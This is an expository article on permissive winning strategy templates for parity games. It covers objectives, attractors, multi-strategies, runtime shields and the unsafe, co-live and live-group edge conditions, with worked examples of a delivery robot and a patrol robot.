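# Permissive winning strategy templates for parity games

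## Games on graphs, winning conditions and shields

A strategy template describes many winning strategies of a two-player game at once. In these games, two players move a token around a finite graph forever, and an objective defines which infinite paths count as wins. The system player represents something an engineer designs, such as a robot's control software. The environment player represents whatever the engineer does not control, such as traffic, people or the weather. A winning strategy for the system player is therefore a controller that behaves correctly whatever the environment does.

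Ordinary algorithms for such games return one winning strategy. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, gave an algorithm that instead returns a template, a few local rules on the system player's moves such that every strategy obeying them wins. They wanted to handle requirements that change while a machine is under development and actuators that break. With a template, an engineer can often switch to another winning strategy without solving the game again.

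In a 1965 technical report, McNaughton treated the automatic construction of a program from its specification as a game between a system and its environment. According to *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), Landweber found an error in McNaughton's proof, and McNaughton left him to publish the complete solution.

### Plays, strategies and two small games

A game graph is a finite directed graph in which each vertex belongs to one of two players, the system or the environment, and has at least one outgoing edge. A token starts on some vertex, and at each step the owner of the current vertex chooses an outgoing edge and moves the token along it. A play is the infinite sequence of vertices the token visits. Both players see every move, and no move is random. An objective is a set of plays. The system player wins a play if it belongs to this set, and otherwise the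 environment player wins.

The five-vertex game below can stand for a delivery robot in a warehouse.

| Vertex | Owner | Edges | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | system | $a\to b$, $a\to g$ | loading bay: take the shared corridor or the direct lane |
| $b$ | environment | $b\to c$, $b\to g$ | shared corridor: other traffic determines where the robot comes out |
| $c$ | system | $c\to a$, $c\to g$, $c\to f$ | crossing: turn back, go on to the delivery desk, or drive into the stairwell |
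| $g$ | environment | $g\to a$ | delivery desk, the goal: staff send the robot back to the loading bay |
| $f$ | environment | $f\to f$ | foot of the stairs, the failure: the robot never gets out |

In the two-vertex game, the system player owns $p$, with edges $p\to p$ and $p\to q$, and the environment player owns $q$, whose only edge is $q\to p$. The game models a patrol robot that can wait at its dock $p$ for another step or set out on a round $q$, which always ends back at the dock. The environment player never has a choice, but the system player can still run into trouble by waiting forever.

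A strategy for the system player is a function that takes the history of the play so far, ending at one of the system player's vertices, and returns the next edge. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex. The two-vertex game has exactly two memoryless strategies, always waiting and always setting out, but infinitely many strategies that use memory. A robot that waits three steps before every round needs only finite memory, because it counts no higher than three. A robot that waits one step before its first round, two before its second, three before its third, and so on needs a counter with no upper limit, but it still patrols for ever.

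A strategy wins from a vertex if the system player wins every play that starts there and follows the strategy, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of vertices from which the system player has such a strategy. For all the objectives below, the environment player has a winning strategy from every vertex outside this region. This is partly because the players take turns. In rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, neither has a winning strategy.

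### Four kinds of objective

Linear temporal logic is the usual notation for objectives. Its formulas describe positions along a play. The main operators here are $\Box$ ("always") and $\Diamond$ ("eventually"). A set of vertices $U$ serves as a basic statement that is true whenever the token is in $U$.

A safety objective has the form $\Box U$, read "always $U$", and requires that the token never leave $U$. For the delivery robot, $\Box\{a,b,c,g\}$ means that it never ends up at the foot of the stairs. A play that violates a safety objective does so at some finite point, and no continuation can repair it. The system player has to act before that point. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. In a game, this means avoiding every vertex from which the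 environment can force a violation later. This is easy in the five-vertex game, since the only edge into $f$ from another vertex is $c\to f$, and the system player can choose not to take it.

A Büchi objective has the form $\Box\Diamond G$, read "always eventually $G$". At every point in the play, a visit to $G$ still lies ahead, so the play visits $G$ infinitely often. The delivery robot's main task, to keep returning to the desk, is $\Box\Diamond\{g\}$. A finite delay, even of a million steps, does not by itself violate this objective, because the robot may still return infinitely often afterwards. Nor does any finite number of deliveries guarantee that the robot will satisfy it.

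Swapping the two operators gives a co-Büchi objective, $\Diamond\Box U$, read "eventually always $U$". The token may leave $U$ any finite number of times but must eventually stay there forever. In the two-vertex game, $\Diamond\Box\{p\}$ lets the robot make any finite number of rounds before it stays at the dock forever. As *Algorithms for Büchi Games* (2008) explains, a play visits $G$ only finitely often exactly when it eventually stays outside $G$ forever. Therefore, if one player has a Büchi objective, the opponent has a co-Büchi objective.

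Parity objectives cover both forms and a good deal more. Each vertex carries a natural number, its priority, and the system player wins a play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. With $C_i$ for the set of vertices of priority $i$, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, in *Strategy Templates*, write this as

$$\bigwedge_{i\ \text{odd}}\Bigl(\Box\Diamond C_i \;\Rightarrow \bigvee_{j\ \text{even},\ j>i}\Box\Diamond C_j\Bigr).$$

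The parity condition requires that, for every odd priority the play visits infinitely often, it also visits some higher even priority infinitely often. This is equivalent to requiring that the highest priority visited infinitely often is even. If that highest priority is odd, no higher priority recurs, so the condition fails. If it is even, it is higher than every odd priority that recurs, so the condition holds.

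The Büchi objective $\Box\Diamond G$ can be expressed by giving the vertices of $G$ priority 2 and all others priority 1. For $\Diamond\Box U$, the vertices of $U$ get priority 2 and the rest get priority 3. Priorities can also combine the two kinds of objective. In the five-vertex game, assigning 3 to $b$, 2 to $g$ and 1 to the remaining vertices requires the robot to deliver infinitely often while using the shared corridor only finitely often. The play that repeats $a, g$ wins, but the play that repeats $a, b, g$ loses even though it also delivers infinitely often, because the corridor's priority of 3 is higher than the desk's priority of 2.

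### Why parity is enough

The specifications that engineers write in temporal logic are all omega-regular, which means that a finite automaton can recognise the infinite sequences that satisfy them. Some of them cannot be expressed by assigning priorities to the vertices of a given graph. In the five-vertex game, the requirement $\Box(b\Rightarrow\Diamond g)$ means "whenever the robot enters the corridor, it later delivers." A play that starts at $c$ and goes straight to $f$ satisfies it because the robot never enters the corridor, while a play that goes from $b$ to $c$ and then to $f$ violates it. Both plays then stay at $f$ forever, so whatever priority $f$ has, either both satisfy the parity condition or both violate it.

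We can record the missing history in the graph. This requirement needs only two states, "clear" and "owing". A visit to $b$ switches the state to "owing", a visit to $g$ switches it back to "clear", and every other vertex leaves it unchanged. We assign priority 2 to "clear" and priority 1 to "owing". The requirement holds exactly when the state is "clear" infinitely often. The game is now played on pairs of a vertex and a state, and the state updates at each move. The foot of the stairs, $f$, becomes two vertices. The system player wins from $f$ paired with "clear" and loses from $f$ paired with "owing".

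The construction works in general because every omega-regular specification has a deterministic parity automaton. This is a finite machine that reads the play one step at a time, is always in exactly one state, and accepts if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Bertrand and colleagues show that the system player wins the original game from a vertex if and only if she wins the paired game from the pair of that vertex and the automaton's initial state. Pairing multiplies the number of vertices by up to the number of automaton states. A memoryless strategy in the paired game becomes a strategy on the original graph that uses the automaton as its memory.

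Memoryless strategies on the pairs suffice because, in a parity game, whichever player can win from a vertex can do so without memory. *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (2026) attributes a converse to Colcombet and Niwiński, who considered objectives in which no finite beginning of a play affects who wins, on graphs with labelled edges. If memoryless strategies suffice for both players on all such graphs, finite and infinite, then the objective can be expressed as a parity objective. For graphs with labelled vertices, the characterisation in the 2026 paper uses priorities on ordered pairs of labels.

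### Attractors, and where the robot can win

Most algorithms for these games rely on computing attractors. The attractor of a player to a set $U$ contains the vertices from which that player can force a visit to $U$ in finitely many steps. The computation for the system player starts with $U$ and repeatedly adds system vertices with at least one edge into the current set and environment vertices whose edges all lead into it, until there are no more vertices to add.

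In the five-vertex game, the system player's attractor to $U=\{g\}$ is $\{a,b,c,g\}$. The first round adds $a$ and $c$, since each has an edge to $g$. It does not add $b$, because the environment could move from $b$ to $c$, which is not yet in the set. The second round adds $b$, because both of its edges now lead into the set. The vertex $f$ is never added, because its only edge is a self-loop. The round in which a vertex is added also bounds the number of steps the system player needs to reach $g$, which is one from $a$ or $c$ and at most two from $b$.

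The universal attractor is stricter and contains only the vertices from which play must visit $U$ whatever either player does. A vertex of either player therefore joins only when all its edges lead into the current set. When $U=\{g\}$, no vertex joins, so the universal attractor is $\{g\}$. The players can go round $a, b, c$ forever without passing the desk. When $U=\{c,g\}$, vertex $b$ joins first because both its edges lead into $U$. Both edges of $a$ then lead into the enlarged set, so $a$ joins too, but $f$ stays out. A robot that leaves the loading bay will therefore reach the crossing or the desk without any instructions.

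A Büchi objective requires infinitely many visits to the goal, but an attractor guarantees only one. If the only edge out of $g$ led to $f$, the attractor to $g$ would still be $\{a,b,c,g\}$, but the system player could not win $\Box\Diamond\{g\}$ from any vertex. To find the winning region, a standard algorithm in Bertrand and colleagues' textbook first computes the system player's attractor to the goal. If any vertices lie outside the attractor, the algorithm deletes them, along with every vertex from which the environment can force the token to them, and starts again on the remaining graph. It stops when the attractor covers the whole remaining graph, which is the winning region.

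On the five-vertex game, the first pass covers every vertex except $f$. The system player has other edges at $c$, so the environment cannot force the token to $f$, and the algorithm deletes only $f$. The second pass covers all the remaining vertices, so the algorithm stops, and the winning region for "visit $g$ infinitely often" is $\{a,b,c,g\}$. The system player wins from every vertex in this region by taking $a\to g$ and $c\to g$. The robot then reaches the desk within two steps, returns to the bay, and delivers every second step from then on.

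That strategy is one of many that win. The game has six memoryless strategies, two choices at $a$ times three at $c$, and three of them win from the whole region: $a\to g$ with $c\to g$, $a\to b$ with $c\to g$, and $a\to g$ with $c\to a$. Combining $a\to b$ with $c\to a$ fails, although each move occurs in a winning strategy. Infinitely many strategies with memory also win. For example, the robot can make any fixed number of circuits of $a, b, c$ before each delivery.

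### Shields

A shield is a runtime component that overrides or reweights an agent's proposed actions to enforce a specification. The agent is often a policy from reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error for reward and does not by itself guarantee correctness. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance by solving a safety game on a coarse model of the environment. They place it either before the agent, to supply a list of safe actions, or after the agent, to replace only unsafe actions. In the five-vertex game, a shield for "never visit $f$" blocks only $c\to f$. The robot can still choose $a\to b$ and $c\to a$ every time, and if the traffic keeps sending it to the crossing, it will circle for ever without making a delivery. The shield never intervenes, because no finite part of that play breaks a safety rule. Enforcing progress requires a liveness objective, under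 which something good must happen eventually or repeatedly, such as $\Box\Diamond\{g\}$. Making the robot follow a single winning strategy, say $a\to g$ and $c\to g$, would enforce this objective, but the shield would then block every trip through the corridor, including harmless ones that the policy has learned to prefer because they earn more reward. A good shield leaves the agent as many moves as correctness permits. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which builds shields from strategy templates, gives two reasons for the field's concentration on safety. A shield that permits every correct behaviour is tractable to compute for safety, whereas liveness does not easily lend itself to permissive strategies. Liveness also becomes apparent only in the infinite limit, while a shield at runtime has only a finite history to go on.

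## Why liveness objectives have no most permissive strategy

To leave an agent as many moves as possible, a shield needs a multi-strategy, which is a rule that gives the acceptable moves at each point of a play. It maps every history that ends at a system vertex $v$ to a non-empty set of successors of $v$, and the system player may move to any vertex in that set. A play is consistent with a multi-strategy if all the system player's moves obey it, while the environment player moves freely. A multi-strategy is winning from a vertex if the system player wins every consistent play that starts there. An ordinary strategy is a multi-strategy in which every set has one element.

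Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies* (2002), wanted large sets for much the same reasons that later led to templates, namely unavailable actions and later changes to the controller. They compare multi-strategies by the plays they allow. Let $\mathrm{Beh}(v,\sigma)$ be the set of plays from $v$ consistent with $\sigma$ if $\sigma$ wins from $v$, and the empty set if it does not. Then $\sigma$ is at least as permissive as $\sigma'$ when

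$$\mathrm{Beh}(v,\sigma')\subseteq\mathrm{Beh}(v,\sigma)\quad\text{for every vertex } v.$$

Because of the empty set, a multi-strategy gains nothing by allowing everything at vertices from which it loses. A most permissive, or greatest, winning multi-strategy wins from the whole winning region and is at least as permissive as every other multi-strategy that does so.

Two winning multi-strategies need not be comparable. In the five-vertex game with the objective $\Box\Diamond\{g\}$, one winning multi-strategy allows the robot both edges at the bay $a$ but only $c\to g$ at the crossing $c$. Another allows only $a\to g$ at the bay but both $c\to a$ and $c\to g$ at the crossing. Neither contains the other, and merging them vertex by vertex would allow both $a\to b$ and $c\to a$, a losing combination.

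### Safety games have a greatest winning multi-strategy

For a safety objective $\Box U$ with winning region $W$, let $\sigma_W$ be the multi-strategy that allows every system edge from $W$ back into $W$. It needs no memory, and Bernet and colleagues show that it is the greatest winning multi-strategy.

First, $\sigma_W$ is winning. Every system vertex in $W$ has a successor in $W$. Every successor of an environment vertex in $W$ is also in $W$, since otherwise the environment player could move the token to a vertex from which it can force a violation. A play consistent with $\sigma_W$ that starts in $W$ therefore never leaves $W$, which is a subset of $U$.

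Suppose a winning multi-strategy $\sigma$ allows a play that starts in $W$ and leaves it. The play must leave on a system move, because environment moves from $W$ stay in $W$. From the vertex it reaches, the environment player can force the token out of $U$ in finitely many steps. So $\sigma$ also allows a play that violates $\Box U$, which contradicts $\sigma$ being winning. Therefore every play that $\sigma$ allows from $W$ stays in $W$, so $\sigma_W$ allows it too.

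The delivery robot's shield for "never visit $f$" is this multi-strategy. Anand and colleagues use the same result for the unsafe edges in their templates.

### The two-vertex game has none

Let the patrol robot's objective be $\Box\Diamond\{q\}$, to keep making rounds forever. For each number $n$, let the strategy $\sigma_n$ allow both edges until the robot has waited $n$ steps in a row, and then allow only $p\to q$. Each $\sigma_n$ wins because the robot visits $q$ at least once in every $n+2$ steps.

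Suppose some winning multi-strategy $\tau$ is at least as permissive as all the $\sigma_n$, and let the play start at $p$. For every $k\geq 0$, the multi-strategy $\sigma_{k+1}$ allows the robot to wait $k+1$ steps before its first round, so $\tau$ must allow one more wait after the first $k$. Hence $\tau$ allows $p\to p$ at every history of the play $p,p,p,\dots$, so that play is consistent with $\tau$. It never visits $q$, so $\tau$ does not win.

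The moves a multi-strategy allows depend only on the finite history, so if it allows every prefix of an infinite play, it allows the play itself. This does no harm with a safety objective, because a play whose prefixes all stay in $U$ stays in $U$. With a Büchi objective, however, every prefix of a losing play can also be a prefix of some winning play. For example, a player can wait for any finite time and still win, but loses by waiting forever. A multi-strategy that allows every finite wait therefore also allows the losing play.

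The game does not even have a maximal winning multi-strategy, one that no other winning multi-strategy strictly contains. Starting from $p$, any winning multi-strategy $\sigma$ must forbid another wait after some number of waits. We can allow one more wait at that point and then continue as if it had not happened. Each new play is a winning play of $\sigma$ with one extra $p$, so the more permissive multi-strategy still wins. A winning multi-strategy with $M$ memory states can allow at most $M-1$ waits in a row, because $M$ waits in a row would bring the memory back to an earlier state, and the robot could then repeat the same waits forever.

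Bernet and colleagues prove more generally that a parity game has a greatest winning multi-strategy only if every infinite path inside the winning region wins, in which case the game is in effect a safety game. If some path in the region loses, then for every finite prefix of that path there is a winning multi-strategy that allows the prefix and starts playing to win only afterwards. A multi-strategy that contained all of these would allow the whole losing path. The same argument also rules out a greatest winning multi-strategy for the co-Büchi objective $\Diamond\Box\{p\}$ in the two-vertex game, because the path that alternates between $p$ and $q$ loses although each of its prefixes is allowed by some winning multi-strategy.

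Some liveness objectives have a greatest winning multi-strategy on particular graphs. If the delivery robot only has to visit the crossing or the desk infinitely often, $\Box\Diamond\{c,g\}$, then blocking $c\to f$ is enough, because every cycle among $a,b,c,g$ contains one of the two. If the goal is $g$ alone, the cycle $a,b,c$ loses, so there is no greatest winning multi-strategy.

### All winning strategies, and a rule for them

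A Büchi game, like every game, has a set of all winning strategies. This set consists of the strategies whose plays from the winning region all satisfy the objective, and the objective describes it exactly. But no rule that specifies the permitted moves after each history allows all the plays of these strategies and no losing play.

The general definition in Anand and colleagues' paper allows any set of temporal-logic formulas as a template. So in a game that the system player wins from every vertex, such as the two-vertex game, the objective itself would count as a maximally permissive template. It would be of little use to an engineer, because "visit the goal infinitely often" does not help in choosing an edge at a vertex far from the goal.

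The impossibility proof does not apply to a template of unsafe edges, co-live edges and live groups, because the template contains conditions on the infinite play. The two-vertex game needs only the condition that a play visiting $p$ infinitely often must also take $p\to q$ infinitely often. The winning strategies are exactly those that meet this condition, including the one that waits one step, then two, then three, and so on. The condition is local because it involves only the edges at which the system player has to act.

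No finite history violates the condition, so whoever executes the template must still choose $p\to q$ at some point. A winning multi-strategy does not require this, since any sequence of permitted moves wins. Researchers who wanted to keep this property had to give up on capturing all winning behaviour.

### Bounding the delay

Bernet and colleagues call a winning multi-strategy permissive if it allows every play that any memoryless winning multi-strategy allows. Every parity game has a permissive multi-strategy with finite memory.

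The construction rests on a property of memoryless play. Suppose a play of a memoryless winning multi-strategy visits a vertex of odd priority $i$ twice and meets no higher priority in between. The same moves are available on both visits, so the players could repeat the stretch between them for ever, and the highest priority on that stretch is odd. This would be a losing play. If the graph has $n_i$ vertices of priority $i$, the play can therefore make at most $n_i$ visits to priority $i$ before it meets a higher one. (Bernet and colleagues let the smallest recurring priority decide the winner, so their version has "smaller" where this one has "higher".)

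A bound on the number of visits is a safety condition. Bernet and colleagues add a counter for each odd priority to the vertices of the game. A visit to an odd priority raises its counter, and a visit to a higher priority resets it. The counters work like the digits of a number, so when one is full, the next visit carries over to the counter of the next higher odd priority. The system player loses if the highest counter overflows. The new game is a safety game, so it has a greatest winning multi-strategy. With the counters as memory, this becomes a permissive multi-strategy for the original game.

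In the five-vertex game with goal $g$, four vertices ($a$, $b$, $c$ and $f$) have priority 1, so the robot may make a total of four visits to them between deliveries. Starting from the loading bay, it can take the corridor, turn back at the crossing and return to the bay, but then it has to use the direct lane. No memoryless winning multi-strategy allows this trip, because the trip uses both $a\to b$ and $c\to a$. Part of this extra freedom depends on $f$, which the robot never visits. If we delete $f$, the bound falls to three, and a robot that has come from the bay through the corridor may no longer turn back.

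In the two-vertex game, only $p$ has priority 1, so the robot may visit it once between rounds and may never wait. The guarantee still holds, since the only memoryless winning strategy there always sets out at once. An engineer can raise the bound, and each increase allows more plays, but no bound allows them all. Bernet and colleagues note that their method can be extended to contain all strategies with memory of a given size.

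The memory has $\prod_{i\ \text{odd}}(n_i+1)$ states, which grows exponentially with the number of priorities. But the controller only needs to store one value per vertex, the largest counter value from which the system player can still win the safety game. At runtime, it permits a move if the updated counter does not exceed the value stored at the target. For $n$ vertices and $d$ priorities, the algorithm takes $O(n^{d/2+1})$ time and $O(nd\log n)$ space. In 2002 these bounds matched the best known for the simpler task of finding the winning region. Bernet and colleagues left open whether less memory would be enough. Memory polynomial in the sum of the $n_i$ would have given a polynomial-time algorithm for solving parity games.

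If an objective requires memory, there may be no memoryless winning strategies, so requiring a multi-strategy to contain all of them may require nothing. In a Muller game, the winner depends on exactly which set of vertices the play visits infinitely often. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to each of two desks, choosing between them at a junction. A memoryless strategy would always choose the same desk. Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012), in *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, extend permissiveness to such games with scores. The score of a set of vertices is the number of times the play has visited the whole set since it last visited a vertex outside it. An earlier theorem shows that a player who can win can do so while keeping the score at or below 2 for every set that would make the opponent win. Neider and colleagues therefore call a winning multi-strategy permissive if it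 contains every multi-strategy that keeps these scores at or below 2.

The patrol robot loses if it ends up visiting only $p$, and the score of $\{p\}$ is the number of consecutive visits to $p$. The rule that Neider and colleagues compute lets the robot wait one step before each round, because a second wait would raise the score to 3. They compute the rule by solving a safety game, which has at most $(n!)^3$ vertices for a Muller game with $n$ vertices. Algorithms can solve a safety game in time linear in its size, but for a Muller game with five vertices the bound on that size is already 1,728,000 vertices.

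Both reductions to safety games preserve which player can win from each vertex, but not which plays win. The safety game counts a play as lost as soon as a counter overflows or a score reaches 3, even if the play could still win the original game. Neider and colleagues explain that, in general, no finite memory can turn a Muller game into a safety game in which every play keeps its winner. The discarded plays matter if requirements change. Suppose the patrol robot later also has to charge its battery infinitely often, and each charge takes three consecutive waits at the dock. The two objectives are compatible, but neither the rule with no waits nor the rule with one wait contains a strategy that satisfies both.

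### Putting a price on blocked moves

Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, measure permissiveness by a number instead of comparing sets of plays. Each system edge $e$ has a non-negative weight $w(e)$, the penalty for blocking it. If $B_k$ is the set of edges that the multi-strategy blocks at step $k$ of a play, the penalty of the play is

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\ \sum_{e\in B_k}w(e)$$

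when the play satisfies the parity objective, and infinite otherwise. The penalty of a multi-strategy from a vertex is the supremum over its plays from there. Bouyer and colleagues prove that some multi-strategy always attains the least possible penalty.

One of their examples is almost the same as the two-vertex game. Blocking $p\to p$ has cost 1. Under $\sigma_n$, the worst play waits $n$ steps each time and is blocked once every $n+2$ steps, so the penalty is $1/(n+2)$. A multi-strategy that allows one wait before the first round, two before the second, and so on blocks the edge less and less often, so its penalty is 0. No multi-strategy with finite memory has penalty 0. With $M$ memory states, it allows fewer than $M$ waits in a row, so its penalty is at least $1/(M+1)$.

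The optimum is not a greatest multi-strategy in the earlier sense. A rule that permits two waits before the first round, four before the second and six before the third allows strictly more plays and has the same long-run average penalty of 0.

The weights let an engineer decide which restrictions matter. In the delivery game with weight 1 on every system edge, the least penalty is $1/3$, because the robot has to block $c\to f$ at every visit to the crossing and can return there every third step. If the engineer does not mind blocking the stairwell and gives $c\to f$ weight 0, the least penalty falls to 0.

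To compute the least penalty, Bouyer and colleagues translate the problem into a mean-payoff parity game, in which the system player must satisfy a parity objective and maximise a long-run average reward. At each system vertex, the system player chooses a set of moves to permit and receives a negative reward for those it blocks. The environment player then picks one of the permitted moves, which accounts for the worst case over all consistent plays. A direct translation needs a new vertex for every set of successors, so they give a polynomial-size version that handles the edges one at a time. Deciding whether some multi-strategy stays within a given penalty is in NP ∩ coNP. Their algorithm computes the exact values in time $O(|V|^{d+3}\cdot|E|\cdot w_{\max})$, where $V$ and $E$ are the vertices and edges, $d$ is the number of priorities and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight.

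### Collecting whole strategies

Multi-strategies allow endless waiting because they merge the moves of the strategies they contain. In *A Compositional Framework for Controller Synthesis*, Baier, Klein and Klüppelholz (2011) redefine a strategy as a generator of decision functions, which determine the controller's actions from its observations. A most general strategy generates all the decision functions that guarantee the objective. The proof for the two-vertex game does not apply here, because a collection of functions can contain, for every $n$, the function that waits $n$ steps before each round without containing the function that waits forever.

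Baier and colleagues wanted to enforce a sequence of objectives $P_1,P_2,\dots$ that arrive one after another. They build a controller for $P_1$, then build a controller for $P_2$ on top of the controlled system. If the first controller is too strict, it may rule out behaviour that the second needs. Their 2011 paper shows that finite-state controllers can realise most general strategies for safety and co-safety objectives. A play satisfies a co-safety objective after finitely many steps, as with "reach $q$ at least once". Klein's doctoral thesis, *Compositional Synthesis and Most General Controllers* (2013), proves that most general controllers exist for every omega-regular objective that a controller can enforce, even when the controller observes only part of what the system does.

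Anand and colleagues accept that this approach captures every winning strategy, which their own templates do not always do, but they say it is more complicated and takes more computation. They did not base the comparison of computation on measured running times, because they had no implementation to test against, although Klein's thesis reports one in the verification toolset Vereofy.

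## The three edge conditions and what it means to follow them

A strategy template restricts how often the system player may, or must, take some of its edges over an infinite play. Formally, it is a triple $(S,D,\mathcal H)$, where $S$ is a set of unsafe edges, $D$ is a set of co-live edges and $\mathcal H$ is a set of live groups. To write the restrictions in temporal logic, we treat an edge $e=u\to v$ as a basic statement that is true whenever the token is on $u$ and moves to $v$ next. A set of edges is true whenever one of its members is.

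### Three formulas

The system player must never take an unsafe edge:

$$\Lambda_{\text{unsafe}}(S)=\Box\bigwedge_{e\in S}\neg e .$$

For the objective "never $f$" in the five-vertex game, $S=\{c\to f\}$. This set lists the edges that the greatest winning multi-strategy forbids.

The system player may take a co-live edge only finitely often:

$$\Lambda_{\text{colive}}(D)=\bigwedge_{e\in D}\Diamond\Box\neg e .$$

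The robot may take the edges in $D$ any finite number of times, with no limit fixed in advance. For the objective "$b$ only finitely often", $D=\{a\to b\}$, because $a\to b$ is the only edge into the corridor. This objective does not restrict the stairwell, so the template leaves $c\to f$ free. A robot at the foot of the stairs meets the objective because it has stopped using the corridor.

A live group $H$ is a set of edges, and $\mathrm{src}(H)$ is the set of vertices where these edges start. If the play visits $\mathrm{src}(H)$ infinitely often, the system player must take edges of $H$ infinitely often:

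$$\Lambda_{\text{live}}(\mathcal H)=\bigwedge_{H\in\mathcal H}\bigl(\Box\Diamond\,\mathrm{src}(H)\Rightarrow\Box\Diamond H\bigr).$$

The template for "$g$ infinitely often" consists of the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ and the unsafe edge $c\to f$. Taking any edge of the group infinitely often satisfies the live-group condition, even if that edge starts at a different source from the one the play keeps visiting. A robot that keeps returning to both the bay and the crossing can therefore satisfy the condition at the bay alone.

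### Following a template

A strategy follows a template if every play consistent with the strategy satisfies all three formulas, from every starting vertex, including those outside the winning region. Including those vertices makes no difference in the five-vertex game with the objective "$g$ infinitely often", since the only play from $f$ stays at $f$ and never passes through a system vertex. A template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from the whole winning region, and it is maximally permissive if, in addition, every winning strategy follows it.

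The templates for "never $f$" and "$b$ only finitely often" are maximally permissive because a play satisfies each objective exactly when it satisfies the corresponding edge condition. The same holds for the live group $\{p\to q\}$ in the two-vertex game when the patrol robot must keep making rounds.

The template for "$g$ infinitely often" is winning. Every cycle among $a,b,c,g$ passes through $a$, so a robot that never takes $c\to f$ returns to the bay infinitely often. The live group then requires it to take an edge into the desk infinitely often. But the template is not maximally permissive. For example, one strategy always chooses $a\to b$ and $c\to g$. If the traffic always sends the robot to the crossing, the robot takes $c\to g$ every time and satisfies the live group. If the traffic always lets the robot out at the desk, the robot keeps visiting $a$ without ever taking $a\to g$ or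 $c\to g$, which violates the live group. The strategy therefore does not follow the template, even though the robot delivers infinitely often in both plays.

*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on games with simultaneous moves, defines a template as any set of system strategies, possibly infinite. Under this definition, the edge conditions are a compact way of writing down one such set, and a strategy follows the template if it belongs to the set.

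### One group or several

Suppose we split the delivery robot's live group into two single-edge groups, $\{a\to g\}$ and $\{c\to g\}$. A robot that returns to the crossing infinitely often must now take $c\to g$ infinitely often, no matter how often it delivers from the bay. Consider a robot that alternates between $a\to b$ and $a\to g$ at the bay and always turns back at the crossing. If traffic always sends it to the crossing, its play repeats $a,b,c,a,g$. It follows the template with one group, because it takes $a\to g$ on every second visit to the bay, but it violates the template with two, because it never takes $c\to g$. Any strategy that satisfies both single-edge groups also satisfies the joint group, so the joint group is the weaker restriction and allows more winning strategies.

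Merging is harmless here because each edge of the group leads straight to the desk. When the robot has to make several steps in sequence, each step needs its own group. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) describes a factory robot that carries raw material between cells $A_1$ and $B_3$ of a small grid. On its way out, it must repeatedly go from $A_1$ to $A_2$ or $B_1$, then to $A_3$ or $B_2$, and then to $B_3$. If all these moves were in one group, the robot could satisfy it by shuttling between $A_1$ and $A_2$ forever, taking the edge $A_1\to A_2$ infinitely often without ever reaching $B_3$.

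### Why live groups cannot do the work of co-live edges

A live group requires the system player to take certain edges again and again but does not stop it from also taking others. The live group $\{a\to g\}$ therefore cannot replace the co-live edge $a\to b$ for enforcing "$b$ only finitely often", because a robot that alternates between the two edges satisfies the group and still enters the corridor infinitely often.

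No template made of live groups alone is winning for this objective, however many groups it contains. Consider a robot that rotates through all the outgoing edges at each of its vertices. At every vertex it visits infinitely often, it takes every outgoing edge infinitely often, so it follows every template that consists only of live groups. But if the traffic always moves $b\to g$, this robot never leaves the loop between bay, corridor and desk, and it takes $a\to b$ on every second visit to the bay, so it loses. Anand and colleagues make the same point with a strategy that alternates between a permitted vertex and the one it should eventually avoid.

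We could mark $a\to b$ as unsafe instead. That template would be winning, but it would exclude a strategy in which the robot uses the corridor for its first hundred deliveries while the direct lane is being cleared.

A co-live edge can sometimes replace a live group, but this also rules out behavior that the live group allows. In the two-vertex game, marking $p\to p$ as co-live ensures that the patrol robot keeps making rounds, because it must eventually stop waiting for good. Under the live group $\{p\to q\}$, the robot also keeps making rounds, but it can still wait at the dock before each one.

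### A live group binds only if a source recurs

The left-hand side of the live-group formula lets the system player satisfy the condition by leaving the sources for good. If $c\to f$ were not marked unsafe, a robot could drive down the stairs and satisfy the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ because it would never visit $a$ or $c$ again. The live group is therefore not a winning template for "$g$ infinitely often" until we add the unsafe edge.

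Second, the "if" makes the condition possible to satisfy. Without it, the robot would have to take $c\to g$ infinitely often. No strategy could guarantee this, because the traffic could keep the robot away from the crossing by always letting it out at the desk. With the "if", a robot that never reaches the crossing satisfies the condition.

### Obligations and fairness assumptions

The live-group formula looks like a fairness assumption, but a live group in a template constrains the player's own edges, while a fairness assumption is about the environment's edges and rules out that the environment forever ignores one of its options. Suppose the traffic is fair at $b$, meaning that if the robot enters the corridor infinitely often, the traffic lets it out at the desk infinitely often. In symbols this is $\Box\Diamond b\Rightarrow\Box\Diamond(b\to g)$, a live group with the single edge $b\to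 g$. Under this assumption, a robot that always takes $a\to b$ and $c\to a$ delivers infinitely often, although the same strategy loses the ordinary game. If the traffic is unfair, the robot circles forever and the designer has no guarantee.

The live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ restricts only the robot, so the robot's software can enforce the condition by itself. The resulting guarantee holds against all traffic, fair or unfair. In the contract paper, Anand and colleagues call a template a strategy template if all its marked edges belong to the player whose objective is at stake, and an assumption template if they all belong to the opponent. In their setting, each of two components has its own objective and may need help from the other, so one component's assumption becomes an obligation for the other.

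### Conflict-free templates

The definition of a winning template has the awkward consequence that a template no strategy follows is winning for every objective, because no strategy can follow it and lose. For example, suppose we mark both $a\to b$ and $a\to g$ as co-live. The traffic can always move $b\to g$, which brings the robot back to the bay whatever the robot does, so the robot has to take one of the two edges infinitely often. No strategy therefore follows this template.

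Anand and colleagues rule out such cases with a test that looks at one vertex at a time. A template $(S,D,\mathcal H)$ is conflict-free if

1. every vertex has an outgoing edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and
2. for every live group $H\in\mathcal H$, every vertex in $\mathrm{src}(H)$ has an outgoing edge in $H$ that is neither unsafe nor co-live.

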